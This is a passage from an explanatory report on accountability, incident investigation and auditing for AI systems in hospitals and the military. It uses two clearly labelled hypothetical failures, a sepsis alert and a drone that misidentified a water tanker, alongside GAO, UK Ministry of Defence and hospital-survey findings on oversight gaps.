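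The directive therefore requires those who govern a project to name someone responsible for each contributing factor, including the correctness of training data, and to agree what that person must do. Senior leaders must keep evidence of how they managed ethical risks. Developers record where the data came from, and a separate team verifies the model. Projects with significant ethical risk should also have an ethics manager and an independent check. For every context of use, a document must state where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable, and staff must revisit it if the context changes.

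The ministry also requires an analysis showing that the division of work between people and AI leaves no "accountability gap". This is a good safeguard if the people named have the power to act. An official who answers for the training data but can't reject a bad batch would take the blame for harm they couldn't prevent. The directive leaves the exact roles to each organisation's senior officer for responsible AI, so an inspector should check that each person named has the authority and budget the role needs.

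The directive does less for outsiders. It requires clearly signposted ways to seek redress where AI may affect people's well-being, but for the details it refers to an internal policy that a family abroad would have trouble finding.

### A missed case of sepsis

Suppose the laboratory installs a new blood analyser that reports white cell counts under a new code. The alert can no longer find the counts, so it fills in a normal value for every patient. The number of flagged patients drops from about 71 a week to 55, which is within the control chart's limits. The nightly check on old records finds no problem because the software hasn't changed.

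Ten days later, a surgical patient scores 34 at 10 p.m., below the threshold of 40. With the real blood count, the score would have been 47. The nurse, who has ten patients instead of the usual six, notes a fast pulse. The ward's rules require another check within the hour, but the nurse does not return until 2 a.m. The patient dies of sepsis two days later.

| Who | What they could have foreseen | How they could have prevented or corrected it | Record they needed to keep |
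|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's safety lead | The fault, because another hospital had reported it in spring | Show "no score" when the count is missing, and warn every customer | Each complaint, with the date and the response |
| Laboratory manager | That other software reads the codes | Tell the alert's owner before the switch | The change notice and who received it |
| Alert's owner at the hospital | That a data feed can break without an error message | Chart missing blood counts daily, which would have shown the fault on Tuesday | The daily chart and the hazard log |
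| Chief medical officer | That busy night nurses rely on the alert | Set a minimum number of nurses | Staffing figures and the reasons for accepting them |
| Nurse | That a fast pulse after surgery can mean sepsis | Return within the hour or call for help | Observations with times, and the number of patients |

The family's simplest claim concerns the nurse's late visit. The hospital would pay as the nurse's employer, but the family would have to prove that the delay caused the death. Suppose experts estimate that 80% of such patients survive if they get antibiotics by 11 p.m. and 65% if they get them at 2 a.m. Of every 100 patients treated late, 35 die, and 15 of those would have lived with earlier treatment. The chance that the delay caused this death is 15 in 35, or 43%. A court that requires the delay to have "more likely than not" caused the death would reject the claim, even though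 the delay raised the risk of death by three quarters. Some US states allow damages for the lost chance of survival instead.

Most of the blame fairly belongs to people the family has probably never heard of. The nurse broke a rule, but with ten patients to care for, somebody was likely to break it. The safety lead had known about the fault for months and warned nobody. Under the EU's new rules, the family could sue the maker without proving that carelessness. The hospital's part in the error wouldn't reduce what the maker owed them, though they would still have to deal with the 43%.

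### A strike on a water tanker

A supplier tests the drone tool on 5,000 civilian vehicles. The tool wrongly marks 20 of them, so the supplier reports a specificity of 99.6%. The supplier's report omits that the test included only 20 water tankers and that the tool wrongly marked 14 of them.

A British unit then takes the tool to a dry region where tankers deliver water every day. In the first week the analysts reject nine boxes around tankers, but the software saves only confirmed boxes, so nobody notices the pattern. On the eighth day an analyst with 30 seconds to decide confirms a tanker as a military fuel truck. The commander, who expects an enemy convoy, orders a strike that kills the driver and a passenger. The aid agency that ran the tanker had sent its timetable to headquarters, but nobody there had added it to the map.

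| Who | What they could have foreseen | How they could have prevented or corrected it | Record they needed to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's test lead | Errors on tankers, having seen 14 in 20 | Report results by vehicle type | Every test result, including the vehicle type |
| Project's senior owner | That the errors could be concentrated in one type of vehicle | Refuse the report until it gave a breakdown | The decision to accept the tool, with its evidence and doubts |
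| Officer who accepted the tool for the unit | That the new region had different traffic | Require a test on local vehicles | The accepted risks and conditions of use |
| Headquarters map staff | That drivers missing from the map were in danger | Enter the timetable | Notices received and changes to the map |
| Analysts | More errors, after nine in a week | Report the pattern and reject the box | Rejected boxes, reasons and time spent |
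| Commander | That the shape of a truck doesn't show who owns it | Wait for a second source | Reasons for the attack and the information available |

The United Kingdom may have to answer to the driver's state, and the unused timetable is the best evidence that British forces didn't do everything feasible to verify the target. A criminal conviction is unlikely because the analyst and the commander believed they were attacking a military vehicle, and the test lead was far removed from the strike. Any claim against the supplier would depend on test results that the ministry would probably classify.

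The test lead probably deserves more blame than the analyst, who had half a minute and the same picture as the detector. But the system's log shows the analyst's name beside the word "confirmed" and doesn't mention the test lead. If investigators have only that log, they will probably blame the analyst, so the choice of what to record affects who gets the blame.

### What investigators need to preserve

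Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Drones may record over old video, laboratories correct results after the event, and an engineer's first instinct is to repair the fault. Investigators should secure these things before anyone changes them:

- the exact model, its threshold and its settings
- the inputs as the model received them, since the corrected medical record will show a white cell count that the alert never saw
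- the output, what the screen displayed, and the time at which each person saw it and acted
- rejected alerts and boxes, and the video with no boxes
- staffing levels, the length of the queue and anything else that limited people's time
- test reports, earlier complaints, approvals and contracts
- early statements from the people involved, whose memories will change once they know what went wrong

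When a supplier hosts the language model, the hospital also needs the full text of each question and answer, because asking the same question again may produce a different answer and the supplier may have retired the model.

Lack of storage is a weak reason for not keeping the alert's records. A hospital that scores each of 500 patients every 15 minutes produces 48,000 scores a day. At a kilobyte for each score and its inputs, that is about 18 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Video takes far more space, so an army may have to delete some of it, but it should keep everything from flights that led to a strike.

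The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That is too short, because a patient may have three years from learning of the harm to sue the maker, and some claims can arise up to ten years after the product went on sale.

Someone outside the unit or company should hold a copy and a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later changes. Investigators should keep interviews about safety separate from disciplinary ones, as air accident investigators generally do, because a nurse who expects to lose their job over an answer has good reason to say little. None of this should delay the repair, since the hospital can copy the faulty system in an hour or so, then restore the missing blood counts and rescore every patient still on the wards.

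## Auditing whether organisations do what they promise

An auditor asks for many of the same records as an accident investigator, but before anyone has been hurt. If a hospital has promised to chart missing blood counts every day, the auditor asks to see yesterday's chart. Few such audits are public in either health care or defence. Most of the published evidence is organisations' own descriptions of their work, even when an independent body collected them.

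### Ten systems at the Pentagon

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review, requested by a Senate committee, of responsible AI at the Pentagon. GAO surveyed ten components and asked each about one AI system. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the components: the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The systems included automatic target recognition, so the review is probably the closest thing to a public audit of software like the drone tool.

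The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these results:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that matched the Pentagon's six responsible AI tenets | Four said their system had none |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after release | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
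| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had them or had begun to set them up |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

The six teams that have found risks are doing what they should. The four that have not are more worrying, because almost any system used in military operations carries some risk, so they may not have looked hard enough. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. That may also explain some of the "don't know" answers on monitoring.

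The four systems without matching requirements may still have been tested. The tenets are broad, and a detector could have a strict accuracy target that nobody had linked to them. Still, the answers fit poorly with the Pentagon's public claim that it deploys only AI that is "aligned" with its principles, which the tenets are supposed to put into practice.

GAO cautions that ten cases can't show how common these problems are. If three of ten randomly chosen cases had a problem, the true share across the Pentagon could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GAO's ten weren't chosen at random, so even that wide range doesn't apply. The findings also come from officials' survey answers, not from measurements of the systems, so a later audit would have to check whether officials who said they would monitor a system did so.

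The findings about the central office are firmer because they come from its own records and officials. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The air force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what the other components did. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter setting how often it must meet.

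A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the office's Responsible AI Division, including one for an ethicist. Three were filled by February 2026, when the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI and thought the real number was higher. That is at least 126 uses for each member of staff. The ratio somewhat overstates the shortage of staff, because the Pentagon's components are supposed to do most of the work themselves. But 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were still unfinished in April 2026.

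GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI staff and collaboration. It also recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that it had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days later. Its officials had also told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being restructured, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the Pentagon will follow through.

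Both recommendations concern the central office, so the Pentagon could carry them out in full and still have three systems whose owners don't know whether anyone will monitor them. Earlier reviews had a similar limit. After a 2024 evaluation, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) asked for a plan with performance measures, and the Pentagon supplied a plan. GAO treated an older recommendation about the content of AI strategies as met once the 2023 strategy included the principles of GAO's own accountability framework. That was reasonable, since the recommendation was about documents, but meeting it didn't require anyone to examine a system.

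### Britain's account of itself

*Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) is the UK Ministry of Defence's own summary of reports that 17 organisations, ranging from the army to a steelmaker, made about themselves. Under JSP 936, each organisation's senior officer for responsible AI makes an annual statement of ethical assurance and must have "auditable evidence" for it. The summary covers the first of these statements and doesn't mention any outside audit of the evidence.

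The summary calls the work "formative" and names a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem across all the statements. More than half of the organisations, but not all, had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Several organisations wanted more consistent contract terms, and the work of turning the policy into practical guidance for particular systems was still unfinished.

However, the British report also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. Readers can't check this because the ministry doesn't publish how many AI systems it has, how many met the directive, or how many it has withdrawn. The senior officers don't test or certify systems either. GAO's "four of ten" is a weak statistic, but it is more informative than the British report's "most" and "several". The summary ends by urging people to act on "the report's recommendations" but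 doesn't list any.

In December 2025, members of the ministry's AI ethics panel suggested publishing case studies that show how teams applied the principles, what they traded off and who decided (UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025)). This would help, especially if someone outside the project chose the cases.

In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook for people who build and supply its AI. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's summary for a law firm, describes the handbook's templates for "model cards" and "system cards", short documents that record what a model or a whole system is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The handbook also includes a map showing what evidence a team needs at each stage and whom to tell about problems. An auditor could start from a completed system card, but the handbook is guidance and doesn't show that anyone has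 filled in the cards. Its part on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote the summary.

The main outside criticism is a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* identifies eight areas where a team would struggle to apply the directive's requirements, including judging whether the evidence and argument are good enough, managing that evidence, and handling how people and AI interact. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, the paper concludes that the directive is a foundation which still needs better methods, guidance and skills. The paper isn't an audit, because it analyses the text of the rules rather than a sample of projects, so it can show where teams are likely to get stuck but not how many have.

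An auditor would also need a list of AI uses from which to draw a sample, and the ministry has no central list for policy documents. In response to an information request, it said that it doesn't centrally track the use of AI in writing them and leaves staff to verify the output (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Much of this may be the everyday office software that the directive leaves out, but a summary of intelligence or of a legal opinion can also affect a serious decision.

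### Which hospitals check their models

Health care studies have much larger samples. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

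Of every 100 hospitals, 65 used models, about 40 had checked their models' accuracy locally and about 29 had checked for bias. The other 25 or so users relied on somebody else's accuracy figures, as early customers for the first Epic sepsis model did. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had healthy finances, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. Poor, independent hospitals are therefore more likely to use a model that nobody has tested on patients like theirs.

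A US government analysis of the 2024 survey found higher figures: roughly four in five users evaluated accuracy and three in four evaluated bias. Some of the increase is probably real improvement, but some may come from differences in how the two analyses counted hospitals that tested only a few of their models.

Both surveys rely on self-reports. A hospital that ran the sepsis alert silently for three months and one that glanced at the vendor's dashboard could both answer yes. Neither shows whether the models passed, or what the hospital did if they failed.

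### What is public about authorised devices

A hospital that can't test a device may have to rely on the maker's testing, but the public evidence of that testing is often limited. In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 126 had been tested only retrospectively, on data clinicians had already collected. For 93 devices, the summary reported no evaluation at more than one site. In a later study of 521 authorisations, *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Only 22 of the 521 had a randomised trial.

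The researchers could count only what was public, and makers may have given the FDA more. But a hospital buying from these makers can't read the confidential files either.

Recalls are a rough guide to what goes wrong after a device is released. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lee and colleagues (2025), found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 authorised devices. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of these faults could have been found before release. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. One possible reason is pressure from investors to launch early. Another is that big companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

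The other 890 devices aren't necessarily sound. Somebody has to detect a fault and report it before a device is recalled, and a model that misses a few more cases each month shows no obvious sign of failure. If hospitals don't monitor their models, a low recall rate would be very weak evidence that the devices are sound.

Government hospitals get more outside scrutiny. GAO found that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the largest US health system, increased its uses of AI between 2023 and 2024 but had difficulty with budgets, technical resources, hiring and compliance with federal AI policy. In January 2026 the department's inspector general warned that its health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track and resolve risks from the AI chat tools that clinicians were using. An inspector can find this kind of gap by asking where staff report bad chatbot answers and who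 reads the reports, without testing the chatbot itself.

### An audit in four requests

The same approach works for any organisation. The auditor draws a random sample of live systems and asks for four things for each one: the written requirement, the test of whether the system meets it, the name of the person who accepted the result, and the latest monitoring record. The auditor reports a gap in the evidence if any of these is missing or doesn't correspond to the others.

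The list of systems should come from purchasing and IT records as well as from the AI office, because unregistered systems are the most likely to have breaks. The organisation shouldn't choose the sample, and it should get only a few days' notice, so that staff supply existing records rather than write new ones for the audit.

Suppose a hospital has 40 live systems and the auditor samples 12. Three of them might look like this:

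| System | Requirement | Test | Approver | Last monitoring record | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Three thresholds | Passed with version 2.3, but the wards run 2.4 | Chief medical officer | Last week | 1 |
| Chest X-ray sorter | Flags 90% of collapsed lungs | Passed on local images | Head of radiology, who left in March | 14 months old, due monthly | 2 |
| Missed-appointment model | "Improve attendance", no figure | Maker's figures, not tied to any target | Nobody | None | 4 |

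The most useful result is the number of systems with no breaks. The total number of breaks is less useful, because the sepsis alert's single break may be more dangerous than all four in the appointment model. If eight of the hospital's 40 systems had breaks, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 4% of the time, compared with about 39% for a sample of four.

GAO's survey covered roughly the first and last of the four requests. Four systems lacked matching requirements. Officials for three didn't know about monitoring, which an auditor would count as a break until somebody produced a plan. Between four and seven of the ten systems had at least one break, depending on how much the two groups overlap. GAO's published counts don't show how many would also have failed on the test or the approver.

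A bad system can have complete documentation. The drone tool in the invented tanker strike had a test report and a named approver, so an auditor who only checked that the documents existed might have passed it. The auditor should therefore recalculate a reported figure from the raw results for at least one system in the sample. Sorting the drone tool's results by vehicle type would have revealed its errors on tankers.

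Armed forces could publish more of this. The auditor would need a security clearance, but publishing a count such as "seven of 12 systems had a break" wouldn't help an enemy, because it doesn't reveal which detector fails in snow. Publishing the same count every year would also show whether things were improving, which neither the British summary nor GAO's single survey can show.

### Why the gaps persist

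Part of the reason is money, since richer hospitals test more. The British officers and Veterans Affairs also both report trouble finding qualified people. The Pentagon may not know how many it lacks. DefenseScoop reports an earlier GAO finding that the department had made nobody responsible for the remaining steps needed to define and identify its AI workforce. Kim and colleagues suggest that when resources are short, outside assurance may be most valuable early in a project. This advice is sensible for developers but of limited use to hospitals that buy finished products.

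Cost is a poor explanation for the gaps that are easiest to close, though. Writing a charter for a council takes a few days, and naming the person who will monitor a system takes less time.

Missing methods better explain why organisations fall short on some of the harder requirements. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. In the United States, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) worked through how a programme would buy targeting software under the Pentagon's rules. It found that the core guidance on testing software left out some of what is needed to plan tests of AI. Separate guidance filled the gap, but a team that didn't know about it could follow the core guidance carefully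 and still plan the wrong tests.

Some teams know the method but lack the tools or information to use it. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Testing for bias is also harder than testing for accuracy, because it requires enough patients in each group. This may partly explain why 61% of hospitals in the 2023 survey tested for accuracy but 44% tested for bias.

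The basic gaps seem to come more from weak incentives than from cost or a lack of methods. Czyz pointed out that the Pentagon's tenets come from a memo rather than a formal instruction, and a team that ignores them faces no obvious penalty. A supplier has little reason to monitor a system after delivery unless the contract pays for it, and CSIS recommends redesigning British defence contracts to suit the way AI works. A maker can often get an AI device authorised without a prospective trial, so running one mostly adds expense and the risk of a bad result. Hospitals have a similar reason not to test their sepsis alerts, since a test may reveal a fault they then have to fix. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, find that both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them are limited. Increasing the number of auditors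 therefore won't help much if few organisations want to hire them.

The most popular explanation is the push for speed, and there is plenty of evidence of that push. In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". By June, 1.5 million Pentagon personnel were using commercial AI tools, according to Fortune (2026). Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) argues that without mandatory testing and more transparency, this spending could undermine the security it is meant to provide.

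Hegseth's AI strategy can't have caused either problem, because GAO finished its survey five months before the strategy came out and the working council had stopped meeting before Hegseth took office. The strategy may well make both problems harder to fix, though. Hospitals also left models untested, even without a declared race to adopt AI. Faster adoption multiplies the number of systems that need checking. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and an office with three people can't double its checks to match.
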